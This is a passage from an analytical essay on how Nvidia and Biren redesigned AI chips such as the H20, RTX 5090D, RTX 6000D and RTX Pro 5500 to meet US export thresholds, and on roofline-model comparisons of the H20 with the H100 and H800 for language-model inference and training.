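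The BR100 joins two dies in one package. Biren says it performs 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which converts to a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's. It originally had eight of Biren's BLink connections, which together carried 512 gigabytes per second, and CXL, a standard link to the rest of the server, which carried another 128. The total of 640 put the chip over the limit. After the rule came out, Biren updated its website to list seven BLinks. Seven carry 448 gigabytes per second, which makes the total 576 with CXL.

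Biren cut the chip's external bandwidth by a tenth on paper and left its arithmetic throughput unchanged. Before the rule, a Biren employee told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight links, so an engineering motive for the change seems unlikely.

The same article raises two problems with the new figure. The US government could not check that the eighth link was disabled. Each die also has an 896-gigabyte-per-second connection to the other die in the package, and the rule did not specify whether "inputs and outputs" meant those of a die or of a finished package. If it meant a die, the BR100 was over the limit however many BLinks it had.

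Biren's smaller chip, the BR104, uses a single BR100 die. Its external links total only 384 gigabytes per second, so it passed the interconnect test unchanged. SemiAnalysis wanted it restricted anyway, arguing that Chinese packaging firms could take BR104s apart and reassemble the dies in pairs as BR100s. The article gives no example of anyone doing this.

Biren concluded that its chips fell outside the rule. According to the South China Morning Post, TSMC had not reached its own conclusion but stopped supplying the company in the meantime. Biren's revised figure may have been accurate, but it did not satisfy TSMC, which would have carried much of the legal risk if the figure was wrong.

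### The H20 and the gaming cards

After the 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia restored the H100's full NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second in the H20. The H20 also has more memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and higher memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Only its computing performance is lower, at 15% of the H100's TPP.

The H20 compares less well with the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but newer memory, with 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second. The H20 has 68% of that capacity and 83% of that bandwidth. But the H200 was not yet on sale when Nvidia designed the H20. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, evidently the H20, was more like the product Nvidia was about to launch than like the H100.

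The H20's specifications also suggest how Nvidia slowed it. Tom's Hardware lists 44 TFLOPS for the ordinary 32-bit units, about two-thirds of the H100's 67, while the matrix units kept only 15% of their speed. Switching off cores alone would have reduced both figures by the same proportion, so Nvidia must also have slowed or partly disabled the matrix units in the remaining cores.

The two smaller chips that accompanied the H20 were cut back in the same way, but less drastically. The L2 keeps the L4's 24 gigabytes of memory and 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, but has four-fifths of its arithmetic speed.

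Gaming cards are subject only to the 4,800 TPP limit, and Nvidia has used both methods to get below it. It removed cores from the RTX 4090D, the Chinese version of the RTX 4090. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* lists 456 matrix units instead of 512, with the same clock speeds and memory. This 11% cut lowers the TPP from 5,280 to about 4,700. Nvidia removed ordinary cores too, so the card is slower in games as well as AI.

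Nvidia cut the RTX 5090D of January 2025 more selectively. It has the same 21,760 cores, clock speeds, 32 gigabytes of memory and bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second as the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* found only one difference, which was that the figure Nvidia calls "AI TOPS" fell from 3,352 to 2,375. Nvidia had not explained how it made the cut.

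AI TOPS is a marketing figure, and an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with the law. A footnote by Nvidia on a related card explains that it means 4-bit operations on sparse matrices. Halving it gives the dense speed, and multiplying that by four bits gives the TPP:

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The second result matches the TPP that Tom's Hardware reports, which is 50 points under the limit. For these cards, the TPP is always twice the AI TOPS, so an uncut card can have at most 2,400 AI TOPS and stay exempt.

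The reduction is 29%. The Tom's Hardware headline gives it as "almost 23%", though the article's text has the right figure. HotHardware calls it a 70% reduction, apparently confusing what Nvidia removed with what it left. Tom's Hardware expected ordinary graphics performance in games to stay the same and doubted that the cut would matter much even for games' AI features.

Nvidia probably gave Chinese gamers a slower card because the alternative, the Bureau of Industry and Security's notification procedure, is impractical for retail sales. According to the Bureau's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the procedure is open to chips above 4,800 TPP if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. But the Bureau's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* states that each notification can name only one end user. That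 might work for a server order, but a graphics card sold through shops has many buyers.

### The RTX 6000D

After the April 2025 letter restricted the H20 for its memory and interconnect bandwidth, Nvidia needed a chip with less of both. It based the new chip on a different design, the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell workstation card with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory. HotHardware, citing Reuters, reported in advance that the planned card would not use high-bandwidth memory or TSMC's advanced packaging and would sell for $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for an H20.

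The RTX 6000D has 84 gigabytes of memory and around 20,000 cores, compared with 24,064 cores in its parent chip. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* puts its memory bandwidth at about 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit of 1,400.

Nvidia probably chose the RTX 6000D's memory bandwidth deliberately. The parent's memory connection is 512 bits wide and carries 28 gigabits per second on each wire, which gives 1,792 gigabytes per second. The RTX 6000D's connection is 448 bits wide. At the parent's speed it would still have delivered 1,568 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia must have slowed the memory as well, to about 25 gigabits per second on each wire. The RTX 6000D also has less memory because the narrower connection supports 28 three-gigabyte memory chips instead of 32.

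Nvidia had not published formal specifications for the card, so its TPP is uncertain. The parent card's 4,000 AI TOPS convert to a TPP of 8,000. Losing a sixth of the cores would reduce this only to about 6,600, still too high for any exemption from the chip limits. Nvidia therefore probably slowed the matrix units too, as it had on the RTX 5090D.

The RTX 6000D has no NVLink, but neither does the ordinary RTX Pro 6000, so Tom's Hardware is a little unfair to list this among the ways Nvidia "neutered" the card. A Chinese company switching from the H20 would still have lost a lot. The 6000D had 35% of the H20's memory bandwidth, and its chips had to communicate over PCIe at 128 gigabytes per second or less, compared with 900 for the H20. Nvidia gave up most of the H20's strengths by starting from a workstation card, without having to disable anything.

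Chinese companies were unenthusiastic about the RTX 6000D at first. It cost about $7,000, while smuggled RTX 5090s, which have faster memory and no reduction in arithmetic speed, sold for half that. Then Beijing told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. By autumn 2026 Nvidia had discontinued the RTX 6000D and its price in China had doubled, more because alternatives were scarce than because buyers thought better of the card.

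Donald Trump declined to allow the B30A. Tom's Hardware reports that it had 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, NVLink and up to six times the H20's performance. Six times the H20's TPP is about 14,200, which exceeds the published limits, so such a chip could have reached China only if the government had licensed it.

### What the cuts have in common

The first table gives each chip's figure followed by its parent's. The TPP limits for the last two cards are inferred from their exemption.

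| Chip / parent | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 / A100 | 4,992 / 4,992 | 80 / 80 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 400 / 600 |
| H800 / H100 | 15,824 / 15,824 | 80 / 80 | 3.35 / 3.35 | 400 / 900 |
| H20 / H100 | 2,368 / 15,824 | 96 / 80 | 4.0 / 3.35 | 900 / 900 |
| L2 / L4 | 1,544 / 1,936 | 24 / 24 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 64 / 64 (PCIe) |
| RTX 5090D / RTX 5090 | 4,750 / 6,704 | 32 / 32 | 1.79 / 1.79 | 128 / 128 (PCIe) |
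| RTX 6000D / RTX Pro 6000 | under 4,800 / 8,000 | 84 / 96 | 1.40 / 1.79 | PCIe only, both |
| RTX Pro 5500 / RTX Pro 6000 | under 4,800 / 8,000 | 84 / 96 | 1.40 / 1.79 | 128 / 128 (PCIe) |

The second table expresses the same figures as the share of the parent's capability that each chip kept.

| Chip | What the limits measured | Arithmetic | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
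| A800 | Arithmetic and links together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| H800 | Arithmetic and links together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| H20 | Arithmetic and density | 15% | 120% | 119% | 100% |
| L2 | Arithmetic and density | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RTX 5090D | Arithmetic | 71% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RTX 6000D | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links | under 60% | 88% | 78% | No NVLink to cut |
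| RTX Pro 5500 | Arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links | under 60% | 88% | 78% | No NVLink to cut |

Nvidia cut the specifications that the export rules limited at the time and left almost everything else alone. In January 2025 no rule limited a graphics card's memory bandwidth, so the RTX 5090D kept all 1,792 GB/s. The two cards designed after the April letter have 1,398 GB/s.

The few exceptions, such as the H800's missing 64-bit arithmetic and the cores that Nvidia removed from the RTX 4090D, are small compared with what the chips kept. Unnecessary cuts make a chip harder to sell, so a manufacturer has every reason to avoid them. The pattern is therefore a fairly safe guide to the next compliant chip.

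How an export-compliant chip compares with Nvidia's earlier chips also depends on the measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that the 2025 controls limited exportable chips to a level of performance that uncontrolled chips had passed in 2020. This is right for TPP, since the H20 scores less than half as much as the 2020 A100. But the H20's memory is twice as fast as the A100's and faster than that of the 2022 H100. No limit has ever applied to the memory size of a finished chip, and the main attraction of Nvidia's latest product for China is its 84 gigabytes of memory.

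### The RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 on its website in September 2026, apparently without a press release. Lilly (2026) lists 21,760 cores, 84 gigabytes of error-correcting GDDR7 memory, a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second and a power rating of 600 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* identifies the die as the 750-square-millimetre GB202, which the RTX 5090 also uses. Nvidia has enabled 170 of the die's 192 processor blocks, as it did on the RTX 5090.

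The memory bandwidth matches the RTX 6000D's to the gigabyte per second. PNY, which sells Nvidia's workstation cards, lists a memory connection 416 bits wide, while the RTX 6000D's is 448 bits wide. Lilly suspects a typing error. If PNY's figure is correct, Nvidia built two different memory systems and tuned both to just under 1.4 terabytes per second.

Neither Lilly nor Tom's Hardware gives a speed for the matrix units, so an outsider has to infer the TPP. Tom's Hardware describes the card's performance as comparable to the RTX 5090's, which may be true for graphics. But the RTX 5090's TPP is 6,704, so if the new card is exempt from the chip limits, Nvidia must have cut the matrix speed by at least 28% to stay below 4,800. If Nvidia reused the RTX 5090D's settings, the TPP is 4,750 and the density is 4,750 ÷ 750 = 6.33.

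That density would be too high for a data-centre product. How much this matters depends on the true score, and there are four possibilities for a die of this size:

| TPP | Density | If it is a workstation card | If it is a data-centre card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Outside the limits | Outside the limits |
| 2,400 to 4,440 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exempt | Milder class: notification |
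| 4,440 to 4,800 | 5.92 to 6.4 | Exempt | Stricter class: licence |
| 4,800 or more | 6.4 or more | Stricter class: notification | Stricter class: licence |

The third row is the most likely. Nvidia's other exempt cards score close to the 4,800 limit, and cutting the score below 2,400 would have given up half of the permitted speed for no benefit. The ordinary RTX Pro 5000 also supports this guess, because Nvidia rates it at 2,064 AI TOPS (a TPP of 4,128) with only 14,080 cores. If the RTX Pro 5500 scored under 2,400, it would cost more than the 5000 and have 55% more cores, but little more than half the matrix speed.

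Some evidence supports the first row. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, saw specifications that put the card's performance close to the RTX 6000D's. HotHardware described the RTX 6000D as a server product, which would have needed a score below 2,400 to fall outside the limits. But "performance" in the Reuters report could refer to several things, and the RTX 6000D's own score is uncertain. Anyone with a card could resolve this by timing a large matrix multiplication. A dense 16-bit speed near 300 TFLOPS would support a score of 4,750, while a properly measured speed below 150 would be consistent with the lower score.

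Even at 4,750, the RTX Pro 5500 would have at most 16% more matrix speed than the RTX Pro 5000. It also lags behind Nvidia's data-centre chips in memory and interconnect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the B300 has 3.4 times as much memory and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth, as well as NVLink, which the RTX Pro 5500 lacks.

### Workstation or data centre

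If the score is between 2,400 and 4,800, the card is free of the chip limits only because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches RTX 5880 ProViz Card* describes an earlier Nvidia workstation card that complied with the 2023 rule at 554 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, a TPP of 4,432. It uses the same die design as the L20, which Nvidia sold for data centres with a TPP of 1,912. Both cards have 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and the workstation card is rated at 285 watts and the L20 at 275. The workstation card could have 2.3 times the L20's arithmetic speed because it was officially not a data-centre product.

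The RTX Pro 5500's name and hardware support classifying it as a workstation product. Its full name ends in "Workstation Edition", and it has four display outputs and video-encoding hardware, which a chip meant purely for AI servers would not need. It fits a standard slot and uses the same silicon as a gaming card. It also lacks NVLink, and fast links between chips are the clearest sign that Nvidia intends a product for large clusters.

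Some of Nvidia's own material points the other way. The card can split into two isolated halves of 42 gigabytes each, and Lilly quotes Nvidia as saying this lets more users share the same hardware in "rack-mounted deployments". DonanımHaber's *Nvidia, AI için RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell'i tanıttı*, a Turkish report on the launch, notes that Nvidia lists a liquid-cooled version as well as an air-cooled one. This evidence is not decisive, because the RTX Pro 5000 can also be split in two, companies do put workstations in racks, and liquid cooling is a sensible way to remove 600 watts from a desktop machine. But BIS need not accept the maker's label. When an exporter uses the notification procedure, BIS asks for a data sheet or other document showing how the item was designed and marketed, so an official would likely notice the product page's reference to racks.

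At least the largest buyers seem to want the cards for data centres. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them at about $11,400 each, and its sources said the companies wanted them mainly for inference.

These numbers probably exaggerate real demand. One source told Reuters that Nvidia's partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a good reason to request ten times what they need. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that about 1% of the cards would arrive over the next few months and 700,000 by the end of 2027. Even 700,000 cards would be far more than these buyers need for desktops.

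The reports of the large orders rest on unnamed sources, but the buyer itself disclosed a smaller one. Tansun Technology, a financial technology and AI computing services company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, said in a filing on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s. Chinese companies have bought such cards in bulk before. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that they bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the data-centre chips they couldn't get.

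Reuters' account that buyers mainly want to run finished models is compatible with the early pretraining tests that Korea JoongAng Daily relayed from The Information, but the timing is hard to reconcile. Reuters reported that customers should expect early samples in December, yet The Information was already describing tests with large numbers of cards by about the start of that month. The testers may have received cards before the general samples, or the clusters may have been smaller than the description suggests. Either way, the tests show that pretraining on these cards is possible at a small scale, but not that it is efficient.

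This use by customers doesn't settle the legal question, because the exemption depends on what Nvidia designed and marketed the card for. But if Nvidia sold the 256-card server rack it has put on hold, it would find it very hard to argue that it wasn't marketing the cards for data centres. The delay is also another piece of weak evidence that the card's TPP is at least 2,400, since below that the chip limits would give Nvidia no reason to wait for guidance from Washington. However, Nvidia also needs to know whether Beijing will let its customers buy in bulk, and it might be cautious about any large product for China.

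In its public reply, Nvidia places the RTX Pro 5500 among workstation products but does not explain why ByteDance would need a million workstations. A spokesperson told Reuters that Chinese makers of workstation chips had enjoyed "unprecedented growth since 2022", and blamed both China's import limits and "outdated US export controls", which cover gaming products that are nearly five years old. The complaint about the rules is reasonable. Nvidia gave Bloomberg a similar answer and declined to discuss shipments.

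If BIS decided that the RTX Pro 5500 was a data-centre chip, the card would lose its exemption. Nvidia could still apply for a licence or, if the score was under 4,440, notify BIS and wait. To sell the card freely again, Nvidia would have to cut its TPP from 4,750 to below 2,400, about half of its remaining arithmetic speed.

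## Why the same chip can be called slower and faster

Published comparisons of the H20 with the H100 differ on which chip is faster. In November 2023 TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the H20's overall computing power was about 80% below the H100's. A day earlier, Patel and colleagues had written that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, and their headline named the H20. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) wrote in *Whack-a-Chip* that the H20 had "three-quarters of the performance" of the H100.

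The first figure is roughly right for matrix arithmetic, where the H20 has 15% of the H100's speed. But TMTPost also wrongly reported that Nvidia had limited the chip's bandwidth. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and the same NVLink bandwidth. The three-quarters figure is harder to explain because no line on the data sheet gives 75%. The H20 has about two-thirds of the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth. Gupta and colleagues took the figure from another source and did not say which workload it applied to.

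The claim that the H20 is over 20% faster is nearly correct for one common kind of work, even though it sounds the least plausible of the three.

### The roofline model

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and the chip has to fetch them from memory before it can calculate with them. Engineers estimate how long this takes with the roofline model, which compares two times:

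Arithmetic time = operations ÷ peak speed

Memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip can calculate with one batch of numbers while it fetches the next, so at best a step takes as long as the slower of calculating and fetching. If the program overlaps them badly, the step can take as long as both added together.

Whether arithmetic or fetching data takes longer depends on how many operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. A chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth is its ridge point, the number of operations per byte at which the two take equal time. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the ridge point at about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and 590 for the H100, using 8-bit arithmetic.

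Below 74 operations per byte, memory limits both chips and the H20 is faster. The H100 takes the lead at about 88, where arithmetic already limits the H20 but memory still limits the H100. Above 590, arithmetic limits both, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

Running a language model involves both extremes. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and uses each weight for every token in it. In the second phase, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and fetches the weights again for each new token. An 8-bit weight is one byte, and the chip performs two operations with it per token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore needs about 2,000 operations per byte of weights fetched, while decoding for a single user needs two.

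Experiments support this account of prefill. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on an A100. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, all four used more than 70% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. At 4,000 tokens, they used about 3% of its memory bandwidth. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with memory bandwidths from 1 to 4 terabytes per second and found that prefill time did not change in proportion to bandwidth.

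During decode, the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Liu calculates that a model like DeepSeek's, serving 64 users at once, needs about 11 operations per byte. An H20 that used 80% of its memory bandwidth on this job would use only 12% of its arithmetic speed. An engineer who looked only at the 12% figure might conclude that the software was bad, even though the chip would be close to its memory bandwidth limit.

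### A 70-billion-parameter model

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in total. It fits on a single H20 or H100. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which sets a ceiling on its speed:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 tokens per second

The H20 is 19% faster, the same as its advantage in memory bandwidth. It takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so Nvidia's 85% cut in arithmetic speed doesn't slow it down for this user.

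In prefill, by contrast, the H20 is slower than the H100. Each token requires two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, so the H20 can process at most about 2,100 tokens per second and the H100 about 14,100. A 1,000-token prompt takes the H20 almost half a second and the H100 about 70 milliseconds.

Companies usually decode for a batch of users together, so the chip reads the weights once per step and uses them for everyone. Each extra user adds 0.47 milliseconds of arithmetic on the H20 but only 0.07 on the H100. Arithmetic starts to limit the H20's speed at a batch of 37 users, and the H100 becomes faster at about 44.

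| Users in the batch | H20 (tokens/s) | H100 (tokens/s) | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | H20, by 19% |
| 37 | 2,100 | 1,800 | H20, by 19% |
| 44 | 2,100 | 2,100 | Equal |
| 64 | 2,100 | 3,100 | H100, by 45% |
| 128 | 2,100 | 6,100 | H100, 2.9 times |
| 295 | 2,100 | 14,100 | H100, 6.7 times |

These figures are upper limits that assume perfect software. On real H20s, Liu measured 81% of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89% of the advertised 8-bit arithmetic speed.

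The 2023 claim of "over 20%" is therefore about right for decoding in small batches, but wrong for prefill or for large batches with short prompts. The comparison was also soon out of date. IFP notes that the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of the H100's five. In the example above, the H200 would reach 69 tokens per second for one user, 20% more than the H20. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so an analyst who looked only at TPP would miss this improvement.

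### Longer conversations

The example so far leaves out the key-value cache, the stored results for all earlier tokens, which a model also has to read while decoding. Users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate cache, so serving more people together does not reduce these reads.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at DeepSeek, lists the cache of Qwen-2.5 72B at 328 kilobytes per token. That model is about the same size as the one in the example. A conversation of 2,048 tokens therefore adds 0.67 gigabytes of data for the chip to read per user at every step. This slows the H100 but not an H20 that is already limited by its arithmetic speed, so the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 77 users instead of 44.

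Above about 4,800 tokens there is no crossover, and the H20 stays ahead at any batch size. This is because each extra user adds more memory-traffic time on the H100 than arithmetic time on the H20. The threshold depends on the software. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would double it, and counting the arithmetic needed to process the cache, which this estimate leaves out, would raise it a little.

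Memory size can matter even more than memory speed. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left and an H100 has 10. With conversations of 4,096 tokens, that is enough for 19 users on the H20 and 7 on the H100, so the H20 could produce about 800 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 300. The H20 would therefore produce about 2.7 times as many tokens with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The practical difference is smaller, because a company can spread the model over several H100s and leave more room on each for the caches. But a buyer who runs the model on single chips and processes long documents would have good reason to prefer the H20.

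### Serving DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one architecture, differ from the example model in ways that affect the comparison. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. They have 671 billion parameters but use 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues also compressed the cache to 70 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of the 72-billion-parameter model's.

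In a large batch, different users' tokens need different experts. Liu estimates that 64 users together use about 87% of the experts, so the chips read most of the model at every step but do relatively little arithmetic with it. If only the weights are counted, this raises the H20's arithmetic limit from 37 users to about 670. But processing DeepSeek's compressed cache takes a lot of arithmetic, so with 8,192-token conversations the limit falls to about 225. The limits of 670 and 225 are totals for a group of 16 chips holding one copy of the model.

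The best measurements on the H20 come from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, which uses the chip at scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, ran R1 on separate servers for prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which generates the response. With 4,096-token prompts, throughput per server of eight H20s was 16,500 tokens per second in prefill and 5,700 in decode.

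The H800 has the same arithmetic and memory speeds as the H100, and its figures come from DeepSeek. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists the rates for DeepSeek's commercial service as 4,026 tokens per second per chip in prefill, excluding cached text, and 1,850 in decode. DeepSeek also published faster results from a controlled test. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the developers of the open-source serving software SGLang, compares both sets of results with the team's own run of V3 on H100s.

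| Chip and test | Model | Phase | Prompt or cache length | Users per chip | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, Ant Group | R1 | Prefill | 4,096 | – | 2,060 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | V3 and R1 | Prefill | Varied | – | 4,030 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | V3/R1 | Prefill | 4,096 | – | 7,840 |
| H100, LMSYS | V3 | Prefill | 4,096 | – | 6,290 |
| H20, Ant Group | R1 | Decode | 4,096 | 48 | 714 |
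| H800, DeepSeek's service | V3 and R1 | Decode | 4,989 on average | Varied | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | V3/R1 | Decode | 4,096 | 128 | 2,320 |
| H100, LMSYS | V3 | Decode | 2,000 | 256 | 2,790 |

The roofline model predicts that the H800 will be 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in prefill, but it was 3.8 times as fast in DeepSeek's test and only twice as fast in its service. The gap is smaller than predicted because the H20 runs closer to its peak arithmetic speed. Based on 74 billion operations per token for the weights alone, Ant Group's H20s reached about 52% of their peak, while DeepSeek's H800s reached 29% in the test and 15% in the service. A slower arithmetic unit is easier to keep busy because delays elsewhere in the system are short compared with its calculation time.

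The decode results look worse for the H20. The H800 produces 2.6 to 3.3 times as many tokens, even though decode is supposed to be a strength of the H20. Batch size explains most of the gap. Ant Group ran 48 users per chip on 16 chips, 768 in total, which is more than either limit Liu calculated. At that batch size, the H20 doesn't have enough arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek could serve 128 users on each H800 and still give each user slightly faster answers, at about 18 tokens per second compared with 15.

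Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that the H20 crosses this line. They used speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in one pass. Checking more drafts takes more arithmetic but hardly any more memory traffic. With one user per chip, going from two draft tokens to four raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 users, more drafting lowered it from 675 to 554, because the extra arithmetic, which had added almost no time with one user, now took long enough to outweigh the benefit.

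The tests also differ in their software and in the number of chips, so the ratios are rough. None of the tests includes an H800 decoding for just a few users, which is where the H20 should be faster.

The simple roofline model also ignores the network. DeepSeek spreads its experts over many servers, so every token has to travel between them. Zhao and colleagues work out the cost when each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back:

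3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second = 121 microseconds

The scheme alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer. Over the model's 61 layers, this adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token, so each user gets at most 67 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chips' memory is. Ant Group used the H20's full-speed NVLink to avoid some of this traffic. About half of the exchanges stayed inside a server when the experts were on 16 chips, but only a quarter did when they were on 32, and the speed at 32 users per chip fell from 675 to 585 tokens per second.

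### One user at a time

A more recent test comes close to the H20's ideal conditions. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes work with Ant Group to run a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a later version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them produced up to 271 tokens per second for a single user with a prompt of about 262,000 tokens. The highest speed reported elsewhere for Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second.

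The B300 was 1.42 times as fast as the H20 in this comparison. It has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and 45.6 times its peak arithmetic speed, counting 4-bit operations on the B300 and 8-bit ones on the H20. The speedup is much closer to the bandwidth ratio than to the arithmetic one, although its second decimal place means little because the two results come from different teams.

It is even a little below the bandwidth ratio. One possible reason is the time chips spend coordinating with each other. For DeepSeek's previous generation on 16 H20s, Liu estimates that each token for a single user takes 0.6 milliseconds to read weights and 4 milliseconds of delay passing messages between chips. Faster memory would barely reduce that total.

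Ant Group also relied on speculative decoding to reach this speed. On two servers, the H20s generated 38 or 39 tokens per second without it and 148 to 174 with it. The 271 tokens per second are for one customer using a whole server. With a million-token prompt, that server has no memory left for a second customer. Prefill was still slow, with 32 of the 96-gigabyte H20s taking 43.7 seconds to read a million-token prompt.

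### Training

Training resembles prefill more than decode, because the chips process many tokens at once and reuse each weight across them. McGuire writes that training needs both high processing performance and high memory bandwidth, while bandwidth often matters more for inference. The H20 is short of processing performance.

DeepSeek's success with the H800 reveals little about the H20, because the H800 has a much higher peak arithmetic speed. Zhao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Matching their peak arithmetic speed would take about 13,700 H20s, plus the extra servers and networking to run them. DeepSeek also designed V3 to need less computation, which would help on any chip. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

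Tencent, the Chinese internet company, trained a large model called Hunyuan-Large on H20s. It released the model in November 2024 and named the chip in the project's README file. Gupta and colleagues examined the code and found settings for eight chips per server and a fast network between servers, which suggest a data centre. From the code alone, they could establish only that Tencent had used Nvidia data-centre chips from the A100's generation or later. We therefore know the chips were H20s only from Tencent's statement, though the company had no obvious reason to name a weaker chip than it had used.

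So training on H20s is possible, but that does not show it is efficient, because a company with enough slow chips and enough time can train almost any model. Judging efficiency would require knowing how many chips Tencent used, how long the run took and what share of peak speed it achieved.

Gupta and colleagues conclude more strongly that better software lets Chinese companies overcome limits based on hardware. They list techniques in Tencent's code, including 16-bit arithmetic, a mixture-of-experts design and a Microsoft library that divides the model among many chips. All of these also work on an H100, so they don't bring an H20 any closer to it. They do reduce the computing power that everyone needs for a given model, which weakens a fixed threshold over time. The H20's larger memory supports their case better, since it lets developers hold more of a model on each chip and avoid some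 awkward workarounds.

### How weak is the H20?

The US government treated the H20 as too weak to control in its 2023 rule, then as dangerous in an April 2025 letter that restricted it for its bandwidth. According to an editor's note to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the government also told Nvidia that exporting H20s violated the restrictions on supercomputers. That objection is about the machine a buyer builds with the chips, so it can hold even if a single H20 is slow.

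Calling the H20 "weak" is accurate for training and prefill but wrong, at least compared with the H100, for decoding in small batches or with long conversations. The US government had good reason to worry about the chip's bandwidth if it wanted to limit how cheaply China can run AI models, but much less reason if it was thinking mainly of training.

A commercial service has to do both prefill and decode, so it is useful to compare the chips on the two combined. Take a request with 4,096 tokens of input and 1,536 of output, the lengths Ant Group used in its decode test. At the measured rates, this request takes up about 2 seconds of an H20's time for prefill and 2.2 seconds for decode. An H800 needs 1.2 seconds in total at the speeds in DeepSeek's test, or 1.8 seconds at the speeds of DeepSeek's service. One H800 therefore does the work of roughly 2.2 to 3.5 H20s, which puts the H20 at 29%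 to 45% of the H800's performance. That is well above the 15% expected from TPP and well below three-quarters.

"Uncompetitive" is the least convincing description, since it depends on price and on what else a buyer can get. Zhang and colleagues, whose team runs all of Ant Group's inference, cite the H20's cost advantages and wide availability. A year later the company was still tuning its software for the H20, which suggests it found the chip useful.

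Like the H20, the best compliant designs that Ning and Wentzlaff found gained far more in decode than in prefill, so this pattern is not an accident of one rule. One would expect it, because the limits restrict arithmetic but leave designers free to improve the memory.

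## Measuring and opening the hardware

Most comparisons of compliance-designed chips rely on the manufacturers' own figures. An analyst who can get hold of a chip can check those figures by running test programs on it or taking it apart. Test programs give a lower bound on the chip's performance, while taking it apart shows what it might have been able to do if the manufacturer had left everything switched on.

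### Testing an H800

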